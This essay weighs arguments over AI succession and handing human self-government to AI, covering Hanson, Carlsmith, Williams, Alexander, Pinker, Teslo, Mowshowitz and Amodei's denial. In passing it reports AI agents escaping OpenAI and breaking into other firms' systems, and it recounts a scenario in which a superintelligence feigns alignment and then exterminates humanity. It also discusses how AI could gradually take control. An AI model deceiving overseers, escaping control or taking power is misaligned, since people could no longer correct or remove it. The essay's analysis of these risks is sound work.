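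*Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* mocks Hanson's argument as the view that people should accept "being murdered by SquiggleBots in the next decade" because future humans won't keep our values anyway. But Hanson wrote in 2023 that AIs were a long way from being able or inclined to kill everyone, partly because developers test and monitor them closely. This is less reassuring now that AI agents have escaped from inside OpenAI and broken into other companies' systems. In any case, his point about changing values answers people who want the distant future to resemble the present, but not people who are afraid of being killed.

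Hanson accepts a future without recognisable humans in charge. In Lantz's paraphrase, he fears that humanity will hold back growth to keep its descendants from changing, stay in the solar system and slowly decay. He would rather have descendants who spread across the galaxies, even if they were very weird by our standards. In *Robin Hanson*, an episode of his podcast about worthy successors, Faggella presents Hanson as warning that the present world order is losing its ability to adapt and will probably give way to something more adaptive. But being adaptive is a low standard for a successor, since rats and viruses also meet it.

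### Fear of what AIs would value

AI safety advocates can reply that they object to what AIs would probably do, not to what AIs are made of. Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2024, develops this reply in the essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. He is worried about AI himself, but he thinks Hanson has noticed a real tension.

In Carlsmith's reconstruction of the charge, safety advocates fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill everyone and to have worthless goals. Hanson thinks AIs are no worse than future humans on either count, and concludes that the extra fear is mere favouritism. Carlsmith answers that some differences are good reasons for fear. If Bob likes murder and is about to gain a lot of power, his neighbours aren't bigots for wanting to stop him. Carlsmith also points out that people like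 Yudkowsky don't mind that AIs run on silicon, and generally care about the welfare of digital minds. Yudkowsky's hope for "beings of light" in a computing network supports this.

The charge depends on whether Hanson is right that AIs will be no worse. He expects developers to train AIs for roughly human roles, which would give them roughly human values, and laws to restrain AIs as they do people. Carlsmith thinks Hanson reaches this conclusion too quickly. A con man can fit smoothly into his victims' lives without sharing their values, and laws protect people only while someone is strong enough to enforce them.

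A commenter on the essay defended Hanson by arguing that assuming AIs would band together against humans is another kind of "othering". Clever people could perhaps overpower everyone else if they united, but they have never tried, because they don't think of themselves as a team. AIs might not either, and any AI that proposed a revolt to others would risk exposure. This is a fair criticism of stories in which every copy of an AI joins a single conspiracy. But humans could still lose out to AIs that aren't united. Europe's colonial powers took most of the Americas even though they fought one another for centuries.

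A successionist can also reply that the test itself is biased. People who trust AIs only when the AIs share human values still favour humans, only more subtly. Hanson supports this by asking whether people today aren't glad that the ancient Greeks didn't fix everyone's values for ever.

Carlsmith thinks we should ask whether the Greeks themselves would be glad if they understood what had happened, rather than whether we are glad, because almost any being is glad to have its own values. Even creatures who loved causing suffering would be grateful that nobody had prevented them from existing. Aristotle defended slavery, but if good arguments could have changed his mind, locking slavery in would have been a mistake by his own standards. Hanson can't easily use this answer, because he thinks reasoning has had little to do with how values change. If future humans would have values that seem horrifying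 even on reflection, the natural conclusion is that people should try harder to influence those values rather than relax about AIs.

But this conclusion makes Carlsmith uneasy. The next essay in the series, *An even deeper atheism*, examines Yudkowsky's idea that value is "fragile", so that even a small error in a powerful AI's goals could ruin the future. For example, an AI that shared every human value except the dislike of boredom might replay one perfect experience for ever. Carlsmith has friends who would be happy with that future. By Yudkowsky's standard, they would be almost as dangerous as a misaligned AI if they had its power.

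The argument that value is fragile can also be applied to humans. Everyone's values differ a little from everyone else's, and a person's own values can shift, even from one day to the next. Someone who believed that every small difference was fatal would trust only their present self to rule. Carlsmith doesn't accept this, and he thinks a great many humans would do much better with the universe than a paperclip maker would. But advocates who rely on the fragility of value should explain why it rules out machines but not other people. If they can't, their view is a distrust of everyone, which isn't speciesism but would be a frightening basis for politics.

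In a lecture at Stanford in October 2024, Carlsmith pointed out that people don't need much philosophy to object to AI killing everyone. A religious believer can object, and so can someone who has never heard of the fragility of value.

### Loyalty to one's own kind

Other opponents of succession admit to favouring humans and see nothing wrong with it. The philosopher Bernard Williams defends this attitude in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published posthumously in 2006. He argues that people can put humans first without believing that humans matter more to the universe. Nothing matters to the universe, because it has no point of view. Humans matter more to *us*, which is unsurprising. If Williams is right, people cannot take "the point of view of the universe", as Sutton asks them to.

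Williams knows that this sounds like what a racist might say, but he sees a difference. Racists and sexists have rarely thought that "he's black" or "she's a woman" was enough of a reason on its own. When they had to justify themselves, they claimed that black people or women were less intelligent or less moral. Those claims were false, and people believed them because they helped keep an unjust system going. But "it's a human being" does work as a reason on its own. When people hear that humans are trapped in a burning building, they send help without first asking how clever those humans are. Williams thinks this reason expresses loyalty to one's species, like loyalty to a nation or culture.

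He argues that speciesism also differs from racism because animals can't ask anyone for a justification, so the only question people face about them is how to treat them. A white man who thought this was the only question he faced about other races would already be prejudiced.

This second reason wouldn't work for AIs, because they might be able to argue back. Williams considers a similar case with aliens. If intelligent aliens landed, he writes, anyone who thought the only question was how humans should treat them would have seriously underestimated the problem. He imagines aliens who are kind, reasonable and better than humans at running peaceful societies. They want to painlessly rid people of their prejudices and some of their cultural peculiarities. Some humans would collaborate on principle, and others would resist under a banner such as "Defend humanity".

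Finally, Williams supposes that these fair-minded aliens decide this part of the universe would be better off without us. People who had promised to set aside every human bias might feel obliged to agree, and if they hesitated, they couldn't be sure their hesitation wasn't another selfish prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left is "Which side are you on?" Faggella's worthy successor is very like these aliens and would raise the same question.

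Most specialists disagree with Williams about the word. Prindle Institute's *Why Speciesism Is Not a Prejudice*, which supports him, calls the opposite view almost an article of faith in applied ethics. Grau, in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends him against the philosopher Julian Savulescu and Singer. Savulescu objects that Williams underestimates how similar speciesism is to racism and ignores how arbitrary species membership is.

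A successionist would also make the complaint about racism, and it has some force. Some racists don't rely on theories about intelligence. They say only that these are their people and those aren't, and they can do terrible harm with no further reason. Williams himself admits that group loyalty often comes with lies and violence.

But nearly everybody cares more about some people than others, and that isn't what makes racism wrong. A mother can feed her own child first, but she can't steal another child's dinner. Slavery and conquest go far beyond the favouritism people normally accept, because they take what belongs to others. Loyalty to humanity has the same limits. It can justify people in refusing to die out or to build their own replacements, but not in torturing digital minds for fun, and it is a poor excuse for keeping minds with feelings in permanent servitude.

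Savulescu and Singer also object to Williams's attack on the "ideal observer", an imaginary figure whom some utilitarians use as a model of impartiality. The observer knows of all the suffering in the world and cares about all of it equally. Williams says that if people felt even a few seconds of this, they would want to annihilate the planet. Savulescu and Singer call this a straw man because it assumes that only suffering counts. An observer who also felt every joy might want the planet to continue. Their reply is fair, but it doesn't answer Williams's larger worry, since such an observer might still prefer a planet of happier machines.

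Williams's view has an awkward consequence for anyone who plans to build superintelligence. If humans can be loyal to humans, AIs can be loyal to AIs, and he offers no higher principle to settle a fight between them. He quotes the philosopher Max Stirner, who thought that a tiger that attacked him was in the right, and that he was also in the right when he struck it down. People who expect to be weaker than a superintelligence would therefore do better not to build it.

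### The comparison with family

The AI researcher Nina Panickssery defends the same kind of preference in *Why I am not a successionist*, but she compares humanity to a family. She concedes that a definition of moral value that required biological humans would be hard to justify. She objects because she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her relatives to strangers with similar qualities. She wouldn't sterilise or kill her family to replace them with people who were smarter, kinder and happier, and she thinks successionists ask her to do much the same to her species.

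Panickssery could accept very gradual improvement if each generation came from the last and endorsed the next, as she thinks happened when apes evolved into humans. She contrasts this with an imagined case in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, until the llamas become wise and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over. The llamas may be admirable, but they aren't the chimpanzees' descendants. By calling AIs our descendants, Hanson tries to liken them to the humans who evolved from apes rather than to the llamas.

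Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, consider how people might appeal to this kind of loyalty to oppose radical human enhancement. People could resist departures from human nature simply because it is theirs, even if it has no special value in itself. Panickssery's position is milder, since she minds a break in the family line more than a change in what the family is like.

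Readers objected that people don't approve of all their natural preferences. One wrote that he also has a hardwired wish to hurt people who oppose him, which he works hard to suppress. Another replied that this wish sabotages other things people want, while a preference for one's own kind needn't. The first reader thought it could, if keeping the world full of humans left no room for happy AIs. He also suggested that people might come to love some AIs as much as grandchildren. That may well happen, since adoptive parents love children who don't share their DNA. But parents who adopt don't normally get rid of the children they already have, so loving AIs needn't mean replacing humans.

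The family comparison supports Panickssery best when she doesn't tell everyone what is objectively best. She says it would be strange to insist that other people should prefer *her* family. But people with different families can agree that everyone may favour their own, and she expects most of them to agree that humanity should go on existing. This gives them a common political aim, but their only answer to an AI, which belongs to none of their families, is that they aren't willing to make way for it.

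### How AI safety can be both anti-human and too human-centred

In the same essay, Panickssery says that if she didn't think the risk from AI was low, she would be very worried about how many people in AI safety would accept replacement by a sufficiently aligned AI. Hanson considers much the same community so hostile to AIs that he has used the words "hate" and "intolerance". Both descriptions can be accurate, because the same person may dread an AI with the wrong values, which Hanson objects to, and welcome one with the right values, which Panickssery objects to.

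Torres's accusation that the field's founding aims are "broadly pro-extinctionist" is compatible with Hanson's for a similar reason. Torres is asking who would be alive in the future that safety advocates hope for, and Hanson is asking whose values would shape it. The paradise Yudkowsky described might contain no biological humans, so a critic can reasonably call it anti-human. But its inhabitants would be kind and have fun, which are things humans value, so another critic can reasonably call it human-centred.

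The two accusations can also apply to one person's views about different periods. Jan Kulveit wants humans to stay in control now but allows that a much wiser humanity might one day choose some kind of handover. Someone like Hanson could find him too attached to humans this century, while Torres could worry about what he would permit later.

The two accusations often fit different people. Brad Carson, who wants AI to remain a tool, isn't hoping for posthumans, but Page would probably have called him a speciesist. A researcher who would welcome any sufficiently happy successor could be accused of hoping for posthumans, but not of speciesism. The field is varied enough that critics on either side can find real examples, and they are wrong only when they treat those examples as typical.

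The accusations of bias towards humans and support for human extinction can't both be true of the same choice. Suppose AIs were certain to be happier than humans and needed everything humans live on, and sharing was impossible. Someone who would let humanity die for the AIs' sake isn't biased towards humans, while someone who would refuse because humans are their own kind may be biased but doesn't favour extinction. So a critic who presents Yudkowsky's hypothetical trade of humanity for happy superintelligences as typical of AI safety can't also say that the field would unfairly favour humans in that situation.

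Neither accusation would be true of a third person who refused because it is wrong to kill people to make room for happier beings, and who would refuse just as firmly to kill digital minds to make room for happier humans.

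## Handing control to AI while humans survive

Someone who refuses to kill people to make room for happier machines might still want machines to govern humanity. Opposing human extinction therefore doesn't show whether a safety advocate is on humanity's side. An adult under a court-appointed guardian can be healthy, comfortable and loved, and still have no power to sell her house or choose her doctor. Handover would put all of humanity in roughly that position, while replacement would leave no humans alive.

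Scott Alexander defended the idea of handing control to AI in his October 2026 essay *Against Against Handover*. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter article about the dispute that followed, Alexander separates two views that critics often treat as one. Successionists want AI to rule the Earth even if it overrides human interests, a view he says almost everyone in AI safety opposes. "Handoverists" put human interests first but think that aligned AIs in control may serve those interests best. Alexander finds handoverism plausible.

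His narrow definition of successionism leaves out the peaceful kind of succession that he said in 2024 he could live with.

### The case for handover

Alexander treats the state as a service provider that people pay through taxes to protect them, settle their disputes and build their roads. If machines can provide other services better than people do, it isn't obvious why government should be an exception. Most people already have very little say in how they are governed. A voter in a large country casts one ballot among tens of millions, and officials she has never heard of make most of the decisions that affect her. She might readily give up that small influence in return for a government that never started a foolish war.

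He describes five versions of handover, which Parekh lists as Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Some of the names come from politics. Kemal Atatürk founded modern Turkey, and its army later removed several elected governments in the name of his principles. A night-watchman state only protects people from violence and theft. An AI with the same limits could leave most laws to human parliaments, so a person might reasonably accept one version and be horrified by another.

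Teslo thinks Alexander favours the last version. In the passage she quotes, he supposes that people have built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it is fully aligned. He says he would then "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity", and asks why people shouldn't simply tell it to arrange the world as it sees fit.

This argument assumes that people have already built an AI wiser and kinder than every human institution, and know that they have, which is the hardest problem. If they had, keeping it out of government would cause avoidable deaths and misery. But the comparison with services covers only part of what a state does. A computer can pay everyone's pension on time, but that doesn't settle whether pensions should rise at the expense of schools. People disagree about that because they want different things, and politics is how they decide who gives way.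 Alexander could reply that a superintelligence would know what people would choose if they thought about it carefully, but that works only if they would all reach the same answer.

Teslo says the most concrete account of handover is *AI 2040*, a proposal by several prominent members of the AI safety community. Its "Plan A", which Alexander helped to set out, begins with a delay. In an open letter to Steven Pinker, quoted by Torres, Alexander describes giving scientists "the time and resources they need to solve the alignment problem" before people "enter the future with confidence." Torres, who is much less sympathetic, describes the next step as people willingly handing all the power to "virtuous" superintelligences, which build a utopia and extend it to the stars.

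Plan A combines slowing AI down and funding alignment research, which many worried voters would like, with a promise to let the resulting machines rule, which they probably wouldn't. A government could slow AI down and fund the research without making that promise.

### Alexander's exchange with Pinker

The letter is part of a long public quarrel. Alexander had challenged Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, to a debate about AI. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), where he argued that "doomerism" may be counterproductive even though the dangers of AI are real. Alexander replied on 6 October with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026).

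Their disagreement about the nature of intelligence bears directly on handing control to AI. Pinker argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. He rejects the idea that intelligence is a single quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. If he is right, there may never be one AI that is better than people at everything a government does.

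Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that at some point the series will surpass humans. He cites studies showing that rats and primates that do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. AIs show the same pattern: the models that translate best also write the best sonnets. He reminds Pinker that in 2019, 2022 and 2023 Pinker doubted how far the technology would improve, and points out that an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in the mathematics of fluids.

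Alexander has the stronger argument. AI has improved in so many subjects at once that it would be rash to count on governing being an exception. But handover requires more than ability, because a system that excels at mathematics, sonnets and forecasting could also excel at running a country for its own purposes.

Pinker's answer of 23 November, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), opens with a scene that illustrates this, though Pinker quotes it as an example of doomsaying. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote, a superintelligence waits until "it looks like alignment was solved", then cures most diseases and ends poverty. It later finds people too much of an impediment and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons. Until then, grateful citizens would have had every reason to think that handing over control had worked. Plan A differs from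 this ending mainly in that the alignment is real, and people living through either might not be able to tell which one they were in.

Alexander has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points", according to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical commentary. Robbins notes that both men consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it, but neither wants a ban. Pinker can oppose a ban because he doubts that AI will wipe out humanity. Alexander expects far more powerful AI than Pinker does, so he has to say who should be in charge once it exists.

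### Self-determination

Teslo published *Handing over humanity* three weeks after moving to San Francisco. She was surprised by how little the optimists were offering. In their future, people would become "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation they didn't direct. She couldn't see what democracy would mean in such a civilisation, or when most of humanity was supposed to have agreed to live in one.

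She also worries about what purpose people would have. If machines did all the work, she sees no satisfying account of how humans would stay useful to one another, and she is unsure even about their relationships. That is a serious problem, but handing control to AI isn't its only cause. A country with an entirely human parliament could automate every job and face the same loss of purpose, while an AI government might decide that people need work and leave them plenty of it.

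Her political objections are harder to answer. EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (2026) summarises two of them. People who had given up oversight couldn't know whether the AI was still using its power in their interests, and a permanent transfer would stop later generations from making their own choices. Every generation constrains the next to some extent by writing constitutions and running up debts, but the next can amend the constitutions and, if it has to, default on the debts.

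Zhou argues that an AI could never be aligned with humanity in the sense of carrying out a single human will. He thinks every person, group and AI is a coalition of competing wills, and that no single human will exists if even one mind isn't fully at peace with itself. He rejects "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Zhou thinks the struggle between wills often does good, and that a permanent settlement would create permanent losers, who would be right to reject it.

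This is a good reason to doubt that any ruler could please everyone, and Zhou applies it to human rulers too. But it doesn't show that an AI would govern worse than people do. Human governments also create losers, and a ruler can treat people fairly without satisfying all of them. A handoverist could concede that perfect alignment is impossible and still think that a good approximation would be better than most governments in history.

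Zhou's argument is strong because handover would be permanent. People who lose politically today can organise, win over some of their opponents and come back at the next election, but under handover they could only petition. Zhou's final position is simpler than a theory of the will. He wants it on record that "I do not consent." Handoverists who say they put human interests first need an answer to that, because for many people having a say is one of those interests, and even a kind dictator who gave them everything else would deny them that.

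Torres fears that handover would lead to replacement. Torres reads Alexander as wanting both handover and replacement, with an aligned superintelligence turning willing people into digital beings who then settle the cosmos. Torres also complains that the planners haven't thought much about the transition, which Torres thinks nearly everyone alive would oppose. For that reason, Torres asks in the title of an October essay whether the singularity would foment war.

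Handover would make replacement harder to stop, because humans who had given up control of armies, courts and factories couldn't veto a decision to phase them out. But handover alone wouldn't lead to replacement. Handoverists want an AI that puts human interests first, and such an AI would have no reason to phase out people who wanted to stay. To argue that handover would lead to replacement, Torres must also claim either that alignment would fail or that the people who chose the AI's values would choose ones that favour posthumans over ordinary humans. Torres's two-step account of how posthumans would displace humanity is an argument for the second claim.

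### Whether there is an alternative

Zvi Mowshowitz also dislikes handover, but he thinks most of its opponents have no better alternative. In *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026), published on 4 December, he writes that every alternative he has seen either includes something worse or would soon collapse, except "to not build superintelligent AIs in the first place."

His pessimism is understandable. If superintelligent AIs all obey one person or company, that person or company will have more power than any dictator in history. If they obey millions of different people, those people will compete, and the ones who let their AIs decide faster and with less supervision will tend to win. A general who insists on approving every move will lose to one who doesn't. After enough rounds of this competition, humans will still formally give the orders, but machines will make nearly all the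 decisions. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes the same process.

Mowshowitz quotes a similar observation from an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon". Roon argued that it is easy to oppose a handoff in principle, but that the organisations that have done best over the last few decades are those that committed most fully to the machine future. In his view, whatever their original goals, the result is "giving more of oneself to it."

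The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes that humans stay in control with the help of AI monitoring. Aligned AIs would stay ahead of misaligned ones and use that lead to keep them from becoming capable enough to endanger the world. Mowshowitz calls Barak's post excellent of its type, but notes that the plan would require a limit on the speed of progress and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. The plan also relies on people being able to tell which AIs are aligned.

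Parekh would rather have billions of AIs working for eight billion people than one or two AIs running everything. That arrangement spreads power widely at the start and makes a single disastrous ruler less likely. It doesn't obviously stop people from losing power later, because billions of AIs can outcompete humans as easily as one can.

In *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a weekly news roundup, Mowshowitz sums up his complaint: "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan." This is a fair criticism of companies that are racing to build superintelligence while promising that humans will stay in charge of it. It is less fair to those companies' critics, who don't need to work out how to keep humans in charge before objecting that the companies don't know how. For those critics, Mowshowitz's remaining option is a good answer.

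His conclusion could still be too strong. It rests on a few years of thinking, mostly by a small number of people, and nobody has tried any of these arrangements. Someone designing institutions in 1700 might have concluded that large democracies would soon fall apart.

### Whether people could take control back

People often delegate power and keep the right to reclaim it. A parliament can let an independent central bank set interest rates for fifty years, then repeal the law that made the bank independent. Some handovers to AI might begin like this. An AI president could have a fixed term, and a human legislature could keep the power to dismiss it.

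A constitutional clause letting humans reclaim power would work only if they could enforce the AIs' dismissal and then do their jobs. If AIs ran the police, the power stations and the banks, humans would need the AIs' cooperation to remove them. After two generations without human judges or engineers, people might not dare to try. A well-aligned AI might hand power back when asked, and Zhou hopes that a machine would remember what people had written and "hand the pen right back". But humans would then be free only because the machine allowed it, and they would have no remedy if it stopped.

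Irreversibility matters because people make mistakes about whom to trust. If, for illustration, an AI government had a 1% chance of going badly wrong each year, the chance of at least one failure within a century would be about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Human governments fail far more often, but people usually survive the failure and replace the government. After an irreversible handover, people might not be able to recover from even one failure.

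A defender of handover could object that a yearly risk is the wrong model. A superintelligence might protect its own goals so well that they never changed, in which case nearly all the danger would come at the start, when people chose a permanent ruler, good or bad. The risk would no longer accumulate, but people would have to choose correctly the first time. A trial period wouldn't show whether they had, because an AI that wanted permanent power would behave well until it had it, as the superintelligence in *AI 2027* does.

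A ban is much easier to undo than a handover, although Alexander's letter presents the ban as permanent. If people in 2100 decided that their grandparents had been too cautious, they could change the law and build the machines, whereas people who regretted a handover might be unable to reverse it.

Waiting also does irreversible harm, because people will die of diseases that a superintelligence might have cured. A worldwide ban might also need such intrusive enforcement that the enforcers became hard to remove. These are good reasons to design a ban carefully and review it periodically, but they fall well short of showing that people should irreversibly hand control to AI to avoid a reversible ban.

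### How many people support handover

The commonly repeated figure comes from Teslo. Parekh reports that she estimates 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community outside the laboratories holds some version of the view, with a higher share among people in core roles inside them. Teslo based this on conversations during her first weeks in the city. She can't have met a representative sample of a field whose members also work in London, Washington and elsewhere, though a newcomer can notice things that residents take for granted. She also probably remembered the people most eager to discuss a benevolent AI god.

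The phrase "some version" also covers a range of attitudes. Teslo describes some people who welcome rule by a benevolent superintelligence and others who are merely resigned to it. Expecting a handover isn't the same as supporting it, and the laboratory employee whose remarks open her essay told her that it wasn't his preferred outcome.

*Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026), a LessWrong post, does not make this distinction. Connor Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community "supports handover". Andrew Critch's recollections of his conversations about extinction may have come to be treated as a statistic in much the same way.

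Williams also calls handoverism mainstream within effective altruism, and refers readers to his own October essay for the details. "Mainstream" could mean that most effective altruists want handover, or that they can argue for it at a conference without shocking anyone. Alexander's essay makes the latter easy to believe, but showing that most want handover would require a survey, which neither Teslo's conversations nor Williams's description can replace.

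Other insiders disagree about whether their colleagues share a view on handover. Dean Ball of OpenAI has called it "the silent consensus", but Mowshowitz reports that the alignment researcher Jan Leike denied this and disavowed the view. A silent consensus is hard to test because people's silence doesn't show whether they agree.

Williams says that handover is "extremely unpopular" with the general public. That is very likely true, though pollsters mostly ask about something slightly different. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published in 2025, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, so it had a stake in the answers, but the wording is unlikely to explain all of so wide a gap. People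 who insist that AI be controllable presumably oppose handing control to it. To measure opinion on handover itself, a pollster would have to ask about it directly, with separate questions about an AI that advises ministers, one that runs the tax office and one that nobody can dismiss.

### Amodei's denial

On 25 November 2026, Axios reported that executives at other AI companies were pushing back against a view it described as common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Dario Amodei denied on X the same day that he wanted people to "surrender human free will" to AI, and called the suggestion absurd, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). He said AI should answer to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never trade away self-determination for efficiency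 or security.

凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026) gives more of Amodei's reasoning. He wrote that the argument against autocracy applies word for word to government by AI, and that handing governance to AI is a bad idea. He distinguished this from letting AI do particular tasks with less supervision, such as driving, designing cancer drugs or writing a whole piece of software. But he said that recursive self-improvement, in which AIs build better AIs without human involvement, may need limits. He also accused his rivals of posturing about human control while selling products that automate just as much.

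Williams doesn't believe him. He thinks support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's own writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Some of the evidence for this suspicion is public. Parekh notes that Amodei once named the *Culture* novels, which Musk also admires, as the closest picture of a good future. He also notes that Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown said in a 2025 interview that he expected a "handoff". *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) reports that an old Anthropic slide, which came to light in a lawsuit, described the future the company hoped for as a "utopia ruled by god in a box."

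The slide is embarrassing, but it is weak evidence about Amodei. Mowshowitz dates it to 2023, doubts that it went through full corporate approval and says it wasn't Amodei talking. He also looked for earlier statements that contradicted the denial, and concluded that Amodei has held this position in public all along. Brown's remark is evidence of his own views, and expecting a handoff isn't the same as wanting one. The *Culture* is harder to dismiss, because its people leave the important decisions to AIs. Anyone who holds it up as a good future ought to say whether he would do the same. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei's post didn't address his earlier remarks on the subject.

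Nearly everyone in this dispute had a commercial motive. Anthropic had just sold shares to the public, so Amodei had obvious reasons to deny holding an unpopular view, just as his competitors had to attribute it to him. His denial is therefore only moderate evidence of what he privately hopes. But people can hold him to something definite, because he rejected AI government on principle, not just for now.

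Amodei's beliefs may matter less than his company's actions. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 90% of its codebase in September and is speeding up work on the next model. Amodei accepts the automation of individual tasks, but enough automated tasks could add up to the loss of control he rejects, without anybody choosing it. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has warned about such a handover inside AI companies. Mowshowitz reports that it wants governments to require reports on how much of the relevant work AIs are doing. Those figures would show how close a company was to a handover better than a statement on X could.

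Lovely argues that democracy should also apply to the decision to build such machines. He says nobody voted for companies to try to make human labour obsolete, and nobody would. Amodei can answer that elected governments are free to regulate him. But if they act only after the technology has reshaped the economy, they can choose only among the options the companies have left them.

### What handover adds to the critics' case

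Alexander's essay and *AI 2040* are much better evidence of what safety advocates believe than anything Page or Sutton has said. Page and Sutton were arguing against safety advocates, while Alexander's essay and *AI 2040* come from prominent safety advocates and describe what they hope will happen if their work succeeds. Critics can therefore read those aims directly instead of inferring them from a shared label or a 1990s email list.

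These texts show that some leading advocates would give up human self-government, possibly for good, in exchange for safety and prosperity, but not that they want humans to disappear. Alexander defines handover by its concern for human interests, and the laboratory employee preferred it because he was afraid that everyone would die. A critic who calls them pro-extinctionist has to rely on Torres's further predictions about posthumans, not just on what they said.

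Even the weaker charge is serious. Most people who hear that someone works on AI safety probably assume the aim is to keep humans in charge. Advocates who would accept an AI government should tell the public so before asking for its support. Those who would not accept one also have good reason to say so, and several already have. Mowshowitz, who has written about the danger for years, would rather nobody built a superintelligence at all.
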